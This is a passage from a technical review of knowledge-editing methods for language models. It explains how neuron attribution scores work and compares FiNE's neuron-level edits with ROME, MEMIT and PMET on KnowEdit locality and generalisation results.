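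They ran two-step questions of this kind through unedited GPT-J and multiplied the residual stream at the last token by the unembedding matrix after each layer. The signal for the unstated subject, "Spain", peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. Direct questions produced no such peak for the subject. They then altered the stream to lower the score of "Spain" as far as possible while leaving other tokens' scores nearly unchanged. This lowered the probability of the final answer when done at layers 17 to 19, whereas doing the same to an unrelated token had no significant effect.

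MEMIT stores the new capital in layers 3 to 8, under a key for "Spain". In the Picasso question, no position holds that key while those layers are running. The model computes "Spain" only in later layers, which can't pass information back to earlier ones. On this account, the second step has to get its answer from later FFNs, where the old fact remains.

The evidence that the later FFNs supply the answer is weaker than the rest. Zhang and colleagues suppressed "Spain" in the FFN's output and found that the probability of "Madrid" fell in that same output, most clearly at layers 17 to 21. This shows that the two tokens share directions in the output vector. To show that the FFN uses "Spain" to look up "Madrid", they would have to change its input.

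Their editor, IFMET, follows the usual edit in early layers with a second one in deeper FFNs. The prompt for the second edit adds a step before the fact, which makes it a two-step question. They report a significant improvement on multi-hop questions. *ACE*, a later paper, describes the same failure at the level of neurons. The unstated subject activates "query" neurons, which in turn activate "value" neurons in later layers, and the method edits both.

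*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* cites work that improved multi-hop answers by injecting the missing memory into attention heads' activations during inference. MEGA's 45% and 25% on the second composition test are consistent with this, since MEGA acts at the last token in the layers where the second step takes place. The comparison with ROME and MEMIT isn't quite fair, though, because MEGA's training prompts on this benchmark included ten logical implications of each edit, which ROME and MEMIT did not use.

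### Attention as a diagnosis, a constraint and a target

A diagnosis only requires that attention lie on the path between the edit and the error. Restoring the pre-edit attention patterns shows this, even if the attention matrices store no facts. Attribution scores come from observation alone, so they need a further test, such as steering.

A constraint like SADR also needs a reference, and it assumes that the unedited model's attention pattern is roughly right. This assumption is reasonable for questions the edit shouldn't affect, but less so for paraphrases of the edited fact. When the assumption is wrong, the result is usually only a weaker edit.

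Changing attention is riskier because the change stays in the model and other prompts pass through the same heads. Justifying it would take either evidence that the attention matrices hold something specific to the fact or a benefit that no FFN edit can provide. MEMAT's constant vectors and MEGA's gated maps both improve answers, but neither provides evidence that the matrices hold anything specific to the fact. PMET's ablation did change an attention matrix, and locality fell, but its objective had no term to preserve the attention patterns. Repeating the ablation with SADR's penalty would show whether the drop in locality comes from editing attention at all or from leaving the attention patterns unconstrained.

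## Scoring neurons to find those that produce an answer

ROME, MEMIT and PMET rewrite whole matrices, so they only need to choose a layer or a range of layers. A method that edits individual neurons has to choose from far more candidates. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each of its 28 layers, or 458,752 in all. Causal tracing is too coarse to pick among them, since Meng and colleagues had to restore ten consecutive FFN outputs to get a clear effect. Researchers instead score every neuron by how much it helps produce a particular answer to a particular prompt, and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores below range from one that follows a neuron's effect through the rest of the model, which takes the most computation, to the one FiNE uses, which takes the least and counts only what the neuron adds to the answer directly.

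### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, worked with BERT, an older model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they took each neuron's activation at the blank, $\bar q_i$, and measured how the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activation rises from zero to that value:

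$$\text{Attr}(q_i) = \bar q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar q_i)}{\partial q_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has activation $x$. The technique, integrated gradients, is a general way of attributing a network's output to its parts. It adds up the gradients along the whole path because a single gradient at the normal activation could mislead. If the model is already almost certain of "Dublin", weakening a neuron slightly barely changes the probability, even if switching it off would make the model lose the answer. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

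If one neuron is scaled on its own, the integral equals $P(\bar q_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching the neuron off. Measuring that directly would take a separate run for each of BERT's 36,864 neurons, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for a whole layer. Scoring reportedly takes 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too fast for 6.6 million separate gradient calculations, so the code presumably scales all the activations in a layer together. In that case, a neuron's score is its share of the effect of switching off the whole layer, which is not exactly the effect of removing that neuron alone.

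A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the grammar or vocabulary of one prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues repeated the calculation for several wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only the neurons that most wordings shared, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely reflects the range they chose, and isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

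Switching the chosen neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing either to neurons chosen only for high activation changed it by less than 2%. The chosen neurons also responded to the relation, not just to the names. Those for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence describing Dublin as the capital, but −0.30 on an advertisement for a "Dublin experience" in Ireland. Pairs of facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons when they had the same relation and 0.09 when they had different relations.

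These effects are consistent but modest. A 29% reduction would lower an answer's probability from 0.80 to only 0.57. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. In Pan and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, this method had an edit success of 18.1%, below the unedited model's 21.5%. The crude update, rather than the choice of neurons, may explain that result.

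The score accounts for everything that happens between the neuron and the output, which is its main advantage over scores that take less computation. But Dai and colleagues applied it only at the blank, so a neuron that contributes at "Ireland" gets no score.

### The gain in log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, wanted a score that needs only one run of the model per prompt. They began with the softmax, which makes a neuron's effect easy to misjudge. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the stream gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to the scores raises this to 0.20. A neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4) raises the first token's score by twice as much but also raises its probability only to 0.20, because only the differences between scores matter.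 Doubling the first neuron's activation, so that it adds (6, 2, 2, 2), raises the probability to 0.64.

They therefore measure how much the log-probability of the answer $t$ rises when the neuron's output joins the stream:

$$\log p\big(t \mid h^{l-1} + a^l + q_i w_i\big) - \log p\big(t \mid h^{l-1} + a^l\big)$$

The function $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that $t$ would have if $x$ were the model's final vector, so the calculation skips the layers between $l$ and the output. With logarithms, the gains from several neurons roughly add up. Logarithms also help find neurons in earlier layers, because the plain probability of an answer hardly changes until the last layers. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, ranking neurons by their gain in probability picked only neurons from layer 23 upwards, while ranking them by their gain in log-probability also picked some as low as layer 17.

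Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores on questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. For each question they set the ten highest-scoring FFN neurons to zero and measured the probability of the right answer again. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Neurons removed | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Highest gain in log-probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |
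| Highest log-probability from the neuron alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Highest gain in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Highest activation | 8.6 | 22.9 |

Ten of the more than 350,000 neurons in Llama-7B account for over half of the answer's probability. Removing the most active neurons slightly raised that probability, perhaps because many of them support competing answers. The score in the third row, $\log p(t \mid q_i w_i)$, ignores the rest of the residual stream. It is the closest of the eight scores to FiNE's, and it did almost as well as the best one. The comparison didn't include integrated gradients, so it doesn't show what is lost by taking the shortcut to the output.

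A neuron can only help produce the answer if something activates it. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that directly raise the answer's probability "value neurons" and those that activate them "query neurons". To find the query neurons for a value neuron $i$, they take the inner product of its input pattern with the output $q_j w_j$ of each earlier neuron $j$. A large product means neuron $j$ pushes the residual stream towards the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to.

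The value neurons were in deep layers, and the most important query neurons were in shallow and middle layers. The two groups are connected largely through attention. Early FFN neurons activate attention in the middle-to-deep layers, which then activates the deep FFN neurons. Setting 1,000 shallow query neurons to zero reduced the probability of the answer by an average of 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. The models therefore depend heavily on neurons that the log-probability score misses. These neurons are also hard to recognise because few of them promote tokens visibly related to the answer.

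### FiNE's contribution score

FiNE's score is simpler still. Because every layer only adds to the stream, multiplying the final vector by the unembedding matrix splits the token scores into separate contributions:

$$W_u h^L = W_u h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_u a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_u W_{out}^l\, q^l$$

In the last term, each neuron's activation multiplies one column of $W_u W_{out}^l$. That column lists how much one unit of activation adds to the score of every token in the vocabulary. Neuron $i$ in layer $l$ therefore adds this amount to the score of token $t$:

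$$c_{i,l,t} = q_i^l \,\big(W_u W_{out}^l\big)_{t,i}$$

Pan and colleagues compute this contribution score using each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For each token of the old object, they rank the neurons in all layers except the last few by this score and keep the top five. FiNE then changes the output vectors of those neurons. The matrices are the same for every prompt, so computing the score takes one ordinary run of the model and a single row of $W_u W_{out}^l$ per layer, with no gradients.

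*FiNE* (Yang, Pan and colleagues), a longer version of the same work, describes the score as an efficient variant of gradient-based methods. If nothing lay between the neuron and the output, the gradient of the token's score with respect to the activation would be the constant $(W_u W_{out}^l)_{t,i}$, and integrating it from zero to $q_i^l$ would give exactly the contribution score. Dai and colleagues' formula therefore becomes FiNE's when the raw token score replaces the probability and the rest of the model is left out.

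A case with two neurons and two tokens shows what goes missing. Let the tokens be "Tokyo" and "Paris", and let

$$W_u = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

with "Tokyo" in the top row of $W_u$. Suppose that the rest of the stream is zero. Neuron 1 adds 2 to the score of "Tokyo" and nothing to "Paris". Neuron 2 adds 3 to both. The scores are then 5 and 3, and "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.88.

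| Score for "Tokyo" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0 |
| Gain in log-probability | 0.57 | 0 |
| FiNE's contribution score | 2 | 3 |

Switching off neuron 1 would make the two cities equally likely, and switching off neuron 2 would change nothing. Yet neuron 2 has the higher contribution score, because the score measures only a neuron's effect on the answer's token, not its effect on competing tokens.

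A real example is an edit that changes the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, a state in Malaysia. The table gives the three highest-scoring neurons in two of the models that Pan and colleagues tested, and the five tokens that each neuron promotes most. L17.U13423 means neuron 13,423 in layer 17. Some words appear twice because the vocabulary contains several versions of them, for example with and without a leading space.

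| Model | Neuron | Tokens promoted most | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | L17.U13423 | Delhi, Bhar, Gujarat, Laksh, Mumbai | 3.291 |
| | L20.U11637 | lakh, Mumbai, Delhi, Maharashtra, Chennai | 1.638 |
| | L14.U10374 | Delhi, Mumbai, India, lakh, India | 1.359 |
| LLaMA 2 | L26.U7908 | India, Indian, Beng, Indians, Raj | 1.106 |
| | L25.U10178 | Indian, Indians, India, Indiana, Ind | 0.971 |
| | L25.U8808 | Indian, Native, Indians, Native, India | 0.750 |

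The neurons clearly have to do with India, so the score is finding something meaningful, but GPT-J's top neuron raises "Delhi" and "Mumbai" more than it raises "India". This probably does little harm here, since neither city is a likely answer to a question about citizenship. If the question were where in India someone was born, the same neuron might do a good deal to make the model choose the wrong city. Nothing in the lists is specific to Pooja Hegde, so the neurons presumably help to produce the answer "India" for many other people too.

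### What the direct score leaves out

The derivation multiplies $W_u$ by $h^L$ directly, but GPT-J and LLaMA normalise the final vector first. Normalisation divides every contribution on a given prompt by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking, but it also multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, which can change which neurons score highest. The division also makes scores from different models incomparable, so GPT-J's 3.291 doesn't mean that its neuron matters three times as much as LLaMA 2's best one.

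A larger omission is a neuron's effect through later layers. When L17.U13423 fires, its output also becomes part of the input to the ten layers above it, where it can activate or suppress other neurons. The contribution score counts only what reaches the output unchanged. A query neuron, whose effect is almost entirely indirect, can therefore score close to zero even if the model can't answer without it.

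FiNE also scores only FFN neurons, and only at the last token. It drops the attention term in the sum above, but Yu and Ananiadou, who scored both attention and FFNs, found that an attention layer contributed most to Llama-7B's answers about languages, capitals and countries. The sum leaves out neurons at earlier tokens, such as "Hegde", so their contribution is credited to attention or to the later neurons that respond to it.

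This largely explains why FiNE selects neurons in higher layers than ROME edits. ROME intervenes during subject enrichment, in layer 5 of GPT-J. FiNE scores neurons at the end of the prompt, and information about the subject reaches that position only in the middle-to-upper layers. In lower layers, the neurons at that position receive little of this information, so they can hardly promote "India". Across the counterfactual dataset, most of the neurons that FiNE selected in GPT-J were in the higher layers.

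Dai and colleagues' results suggest that position is the main reason. Their score includes indirect effects, but they too applied it only where the model predicts the answer, and most of the neurons they found were in BERT's topmost layers. FiNE and ROME act at different stages of recall, so they don't contradict each other about where a fact is. A successful edit at one stage doesn't show that the other is unimportant.

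### Knowledge or token patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that such neurons don't hold knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammatical agreement in number between words like "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, the search found two neurons, one for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the other for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". By the same measures of localisation, grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same layers.

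Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely, although the search had used only the four demonstratives. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but also grammatical with singular ones ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The intervention flipped at most 5.2% of the model's predictions.

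They conclude from this that FFNs store "token expression patterns", which may look like facts or grammar but don't match either category exactly. They extend the argument to ROME. After a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that an edit to a piece of knowledge should also apply to a synonym.

The same method also finds neurons for grammar, which shows that it will find them for any output that a model produces consistently. Finding neurons for a fact is therefore weak evidence of a special store of knowledge. But the grammar result doesn't show that these neurons hold no facts, and the low number of flipped predictions is even weaker evidence of that. BERT had got all of these sentences right, and a model can lose one source of support for an answer and still give that answer.

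The part of the objection about tokens applies more strongly to FiNE than to Dai and colleagues' work, because FiNE's score by definition identifies neurons that raise a token. For example, one of LLaMA 2's neurons for Pooja Hegde's citizenship also promotes "Indiana", and another promotes "Native" alongside "Indian", which suggests Native Americans more than citizens of India. At least some of what these neurons encode seems to be about the word "Indian" rather than her citizenship.

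*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) provides some further evidence that neurons chosen this way aren't tied to particular facts. It tested several ways of choosing neurons in a model that takes both images and text, including an earlier method of Pan's that is apparently the source of FiNE's score. Suppressing the neurons this method chose disturbed other knowledge the least, but it also weakened the target knowledge less than suppressing those chosen by the paper's own method. The paper concludes that the neurons chosen by Pan's method are not strongly related to any specific knowledge.

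For someone editing a model, the philosophical question matters less than whether changing the neurons gives the right answers in the right contexts. A neuron that encodes a token pattern can still be a good place to intervene if the pattern is active when the model recalls the fact and inactive otherwise. Pan and colleagues found that editing random neurons is less effective.

### Neurons for a question instead of a fact

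Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact activate the same knowledge neurons, and their filter depends on this. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption on GPT-2, LLaMA 2 (7B) and LLaMA 3 (8B). They searched for neurons separately for each wording and calculated a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

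Facts that score below a fixed threshold count as inconsistent. In LLaMA 3, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three search methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA 2 and 42% in GPT-2. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3 had an average score of about 0.03. Even the consistent facts averaged less than 0.2, so more than four fifths of their neurons came from only one wording.

The search method, rather than the model, could be the reason the neurons differ, since a noisy method would also find different neurons each time. The agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, because all of them are forms of integrated gradients and may share faults. Chen and colleagues' editing experiments are better evidence that the model is the reason. They tried to erase inconsistent facts from LLaMA 3 by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The last column gives the rise in perplexity,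 a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Neurons erased | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for the edited wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording barely changed the answers to other wordings. For consistent facts, the same operation reached a generalisation of 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every wording generalised but badly damaged the model.

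Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects the neurons that suit the wording of the question. They call this query localisation. To test it, they weakened the strongest attention scores. Activations fell in the neurons for the current wording but hardly changed in neurons for other wordings or in randomly chosen neurons. This fits the order of computation in the model, since the FFNs read the stream after attention has added its output.

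The last row of the table comes from a selection rule based on this account. It scores each neuron by its average activation score across wordings, minus a penalty for how much that score varies:

$$CAS = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

The rule recovers most of the generalisation with little loss of locality. But edit success stays at about a third, so the edits are still weak. The improvement is also slight evidence against the strict form of query localisation, because if neurons belonged to individual queries, there would be few consistent ones for the rule to select.

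Chen and colleagues also give this answer to critics such as Niu and colleagues. They accept that the original thesis is too simple but object that earlier work either pointed out its problems without looking for causes or abandoned it altogether. They defend neurons as the most natural unit to study and the easiest to test. Niu and colleagues would rather study the whole circuit of attention and FFN layers that leads to an answer. The debate has changed little since. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes both integrated gradients and causal tracing as often imprecise, yet still links knowledge to FFNs, typically as part of circuits distributed over many layers.

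FiNE chooses its neurons from a single wording of each fact and doesn't filter them across paraphrases. If Chen and colleagues' results apply to FiNE, its edits should generalise poorly, but the results may not apply because FiNE's score depends so heavily on the answer's token. Whatever the wording of a question about Pooja Hegde's citizenship, something at the last position has to raise the probability of "India", and neurons that promote Indian names and places are likely candidates. Measuring how much the neurons FiNE selects overlap between paraphrases would test this.

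## FiNE: changing about twenty neurons

Pan and colleagues designed FiNE to correct a fault in ROME and MEMIT. After an edit that moves the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model often answers "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympic Games, even when the question isn't about a place. In a pilot test, they applied edits from KnowEdit's counterfactual set and then asked other questions about the same subjects. They measured the over-editing rate, which is the share of questions that the edited model answers with the new object, and the unchanging rate, which is the share that it answers as it did before the edit. Both ROME and MEMIT had high over-editing rates and low unchanging rates.

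The over-editing rate probably understates the damage, because it counts only answers that contain the new object. One edit to LLaMA 2 changes the occupation of the actress Jean Smart from voice actor to cello teacher. When ROME makes this edit, the model also says she was born in Hradec Kralove and is a Czech citizen. With MEMIT, it says she comes from Sárvár in Hungary. None of these answers mentions cello teachers, so none counts as over-editing. With FiNE, the model still says she is an American born in Seattle. In another example, ROME changes Prince Philip's citizenship to the Republic of Artsakh, and the edited model also gives him a different mother and calls him female. Pan and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, but they fit what the equations predict. ROME and MEMIT change what an FFN returns for the subject, whatever the relation, and the model seems to treat the subject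 as someone else.

### From chosen neurons to changed weights

FiNE edits a fact in four steps:

1. For each token of the old object, find the five neurons with the highest contribution scores, in all layers except the last three.
2. Give each of these neurons a free vector $z_i$, as long as the residual stream is wide.
3. Keep all the original weights fixed and adjust the free vectors by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer.
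4. Add each $z_i$ to the output vector $w_i$ of its neuron.

FiNE changes five neurons when the old object is one token long, and more when it is longer, though two tokens may share some neurons. It leaves out the last three layers because changes there tend to damage the model's language. Pan and colleagues write that $z_i$ is added to a row of $W_{out}$, but the dimensions they give mean it must be added to a column. In LLaMA 2, a column of this matrix has 4,096 entries, the same as $z_i$, while a row has 11,008.

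If $S$ is the set of chosen neurons in one layer, the new output of that layer's FFN is

$$\hat m = m + \sum_{i \in S} q_i z_i$$

The edit's effect therefore depends on the activations $q_i$. Suppose $z_i = (1.5,\,0)$. The edit adds $(3,\,0)$ to the stream on a prompt where the neuron's activation is 2, but only $(0.15,\,0)$ where the activation is 0.1. The same scaling applies at every position of every prompt, not just at the end of the prompt used for the edit.

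Written as a matrix, the change for one neuron is $z_i e_i^T$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. ROME's change is $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$, so both are of rank one, and what differs is the set of keys that they respond to. The toy layer from the account of ROME makes the difference concrete. There, $W$ is the identity, the old keys are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the output for $k_* = (1,1)$ has to become $(3,1)$. A change to either neuron alone can achieve this:

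| Edit | Squared error on $(2,0)$ | Squared error on $(0,1)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.2 |
| $z = (2,0)$ on neuron 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| $z = (2,0)$ on neuron 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

ROME's formula gives the smallest total error of any exact edit, but it changes both old outputs. A neuron-level edit changes the outputs only for keys that use the neuron, and how much harm it does to those outputs depends heavily on which neuron is edited. FiNE's contribution score doesn't account for this harm, because it measures only how much a neuron adds to the old answer on the prompt being edited.

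FiNE also picks neurons that are active at the end of the prompt, when the model has read both the subject and the relation. ROME's $k_*$, in contrast, represents only the subject.

### What the optimisation rewards

Unlike ROME, FiNE optimises the weights directly, so it needs no target vector, averaged key or estimate of $C$. It minimises

$$-\log \hat P[o^* \mid p] \;+\; \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\hat P'[\,\cdot \mid p]\,\big\|\,P'[\,\cdot \mid p]\big) \;-\; \beta \log\big(1 - \hat P[o^* \mid p, o^*]\big)$$

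where $\hat P$ belongs to the edited model and $P$ to the original. The first term rewards the new answer. ROME averages this term over many random prefixes, while FiNE uses the plain prompt.

The KL term compares the two models' next-word predictions at every position of the prompt except the last (hence the prime). In "The next host city of the Olympic Games is", it limits changes to the predictions after "The", after "The next", and so on up to "Games", but not after "is", where the prediction has to change. The term does little to directly protect other facts about the Olympic Games, because the objective contains no prompt with a different relation. ROME's objective at least contains "The Olympic Games is a". If FiNE preserves such facts better than ROME, that must be mostly because of which weights it is allowed to change.

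The last term penalises repetition. It is large if the edited model is likely to produce "Los Angeles" again immediately after producing it. Neuron-level edits are probably prone to this because the chosen neurons may still be active at the next position, where they would make the same answer more likely.

Pan and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$. With this $\beta$, a 50% chance of repeating the answer adds $-10\ln 0.5 \approx 6.9$ to the loss, as much as the first term would add if the new answer had a probability of only 0.1%. Despite this penalty, FiNE's text scores lower on fluency than ROME's. The optimiser, Adam, runs for at most 50 steps and stops early once the new answer reaches a probability of 0.9. The learning rate is 0.001 for GPT-J and LLaMA 3, and 0.005 for LLaMA 2.

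### How small the edit is

Yang and colleagues counted the weights that each method modifies. For FiNE, these are averages over the counterfactual set.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 67 million | 400 million | 79,000 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 45 million | 230 million | 97,000 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 23 million | 110 million | 45,000 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 89 million | 450 million | 110,000 |

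In LLaMA 2, ROME rewrites a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 entries, or about 45 million weights. FiNE changes 97,000 weights, roughly 0.2% as many. Each neuron's output vector has 4,096 entries, so 97,000 weights amount to about 24 neurons. At five neurons per token, the old objects must average nearly five tokens. The same calculation gives about 19 neurons for GPT-J.

FiNE is simpler than ROME in that it changes far fewer numbers, but it fits more numbers by gradient descent. ROME's 45 million changes all follow from two vectors with 15,104 entries between them, and gradient descent chooses only the 4,096 entries of $v_*$. FiNE fits all 97,000 of its numbers by gradient descent. This gives it more freedom to fit the new answer, though it has far less choice than ROME about where the changes go.

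An edit at 32-bit precision took 4.7 seconds on GPT-J, 2.1 on LLaMA 2 and 2.9 on LLaMA 3. Pan and colleagues report that this is four to six times faster than ROME and MEMIT. An edit restricted to layer 20 of LLaMA 2 took 1.8 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for one restricted to layer 5, probably in part because the gradients passed back through fewer layers.

FiNE saves little memory. It used 28.1 GB on GPT-J, 28.8 GB on LLaMA 2 and 34.3 GB on LLaMA 3, slightly less than ROME and MEMIT on the two LLaMA models. The weights of LLaMA 2 alone take up about 27 GB at this precision, so no method that loads the whole model could save much.

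### Results on KnowEdit

The main experiment makes one edit at a time from the counterfactual set. In the next table, "aliases", "consequences" and "reasoning" are the three parts of portability. "Other objects" is KnowEdit's forgetfulness test, which applies to relations with several correct objects.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Aliases | Consequences | Reasoning | Other-relation locality | Other objects |
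|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 21.5 | 21.7 | 14.8 | 18.6 | – | – |
| | ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 16.1 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| | MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 40.7 |
| | PMET | 95.3 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 36.8 |
| | FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 37.4 | 84.2 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | Unedited | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 26.2 | – | – |
| | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 49.1 | 40.5 |
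| | MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| | PMET | 94.8 | 56.7 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 92.6 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA 3 | Unedited | 23.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 | – | – |
| | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 21.2 | 34.5 | 41.9 | 31.5 |
| | MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| | PMET | 96.0 | 54.6 | 21.3 | 31.8 | 60.6 | 41.6 |
| | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 90.5 | 63.0 |

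FiNE greatly improves other-relation locality. On LLaMA 3, it preserves 90.5% of the answers, compared with 60.6% for PMET and 41.9% for ROME, with confidence intervals of about one point. FiNE also does best on the forgetfulness test, though it still loses more than a third of the other objects in all three models. Almost none of the locality prompts name a different subject, so the table provides almost no evidence about other-subject locality. FiNE might do poorly there, since many subjects with the same answer presumably share the neurons it edits.

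FiNE's advantage on aliases is more surprising, because methods that disturb the model less tend to generalise less. On LLaMA 3, FiNE scores 89.6%, ROME 74.6% and PMET 54.6%. A likely reason is that ROME relies on the alias producing much the same key as the original name, whereas FiNE needs only that the unedited model would reach the old answer through the same neurons. That should be common when the rest of the question stays the same.

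This result shows that FiNE's edits clearly generalise to aliases, even though Chen and colleagues' finding about different wordings suggested that they would generalise poorly. But an alias replaces only the subject's name, and these tests don't include full paraphrases of the relation.

On logical consequences, FiNE leads the other three methods but hardly improves on the unedited model. It gains 2.7 points on both GPT-J and LLaMA 2 and 0.7 on LLaMA 3, with confidence intervals of nearly three points on each score. In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scores 59.0% on GPT-J and 70.2% on LLaMA 2. These models can often work out what follows from a fact they read, but editing about twenty neurons doesn't have the same effect.

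The unedited models already score 21% to 27% on edit success, even though the new facts are false. This is probably because the scoring uses teacher forcing and gives partial credit for each correct token. That would raise every score that depends on the new answer, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

FiNE is the best locate-then-edit method in this table, but the experiment also included LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. On LLaMA 2, LoRA beat FiNE on aliases (93.9%) and slightly on consequences and reasoning. It also kept 73.5% other-relation locality, more than ROME, MEMIT or PMET. It was much less reliable on GPT-J (25.7%) and LLaMA 3 (17.5%).

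The pattern holds on KnowEdit's other two sets. The next table gives other-relation locality for FiNE and for the best of ROME, MEMIT and PMET.

| Model | Recent facts: FiNE | Recent facts: best other | zsRE: FiNE | zsRE: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 78.2 | 49.6 | 92.8 | 70.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 84.0 | 67.2 | 94.4 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA 3 | 84.6 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 64.8 |

FiNE does less well on a few other measures. On zsRE, ROME scores slightly higher than FiNE on reasoning with the edited facts in LLaMA 3 (56.2% against 53.3%), and FiNE's alias scores are 50% to 60%, much lower than on the counterfactual set. Model size makes little difference to the comparison. On the counterfactual set, FiNE's other-relation locality is 94.9% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, compared with 48.0% for ROME. In the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, FiNE scores 84.3% on the same measure, compared with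 39.7% for MEMIT.

### Newer models and a newer rival

Pan and colleagues presented the original paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. The longer version by Yang and colleagues has the running head of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, but no volume, date or notice of acceptance, so it is best treated as an unpublished manuscript. It adds two Qwen models and a comparison with the MEMIT variant AlphaEdit. These are the results on the counterfactual set.

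| Model | Method | Edit success | Aliases | Other-relation locality | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | ROME | 94.3 | 64.9 | 45.3 | 31.0 |
| | MEMIT | 93.4 | 68.0 | 42.7 | 32.4 |
| | PMET | 81.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 44.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.1 | 54.3 | 52.6 | 38.1 |
| | FiNE | 99.9 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | ROME | 97.2 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| | MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.6 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
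| | PMET | 93.5 | 62.5 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.1 | 63.2 | 55.1 | 40.3 |
| | FiNE | 99.6 | 88.0 | 96.5 | 75.8 |

FiNE's lead is as large on these models as on the older ones. The layer-wise methods also succeed less often on Qwen2.5. PMET fails on nearly a fifth of the edits there, while FiNE almost never fails.

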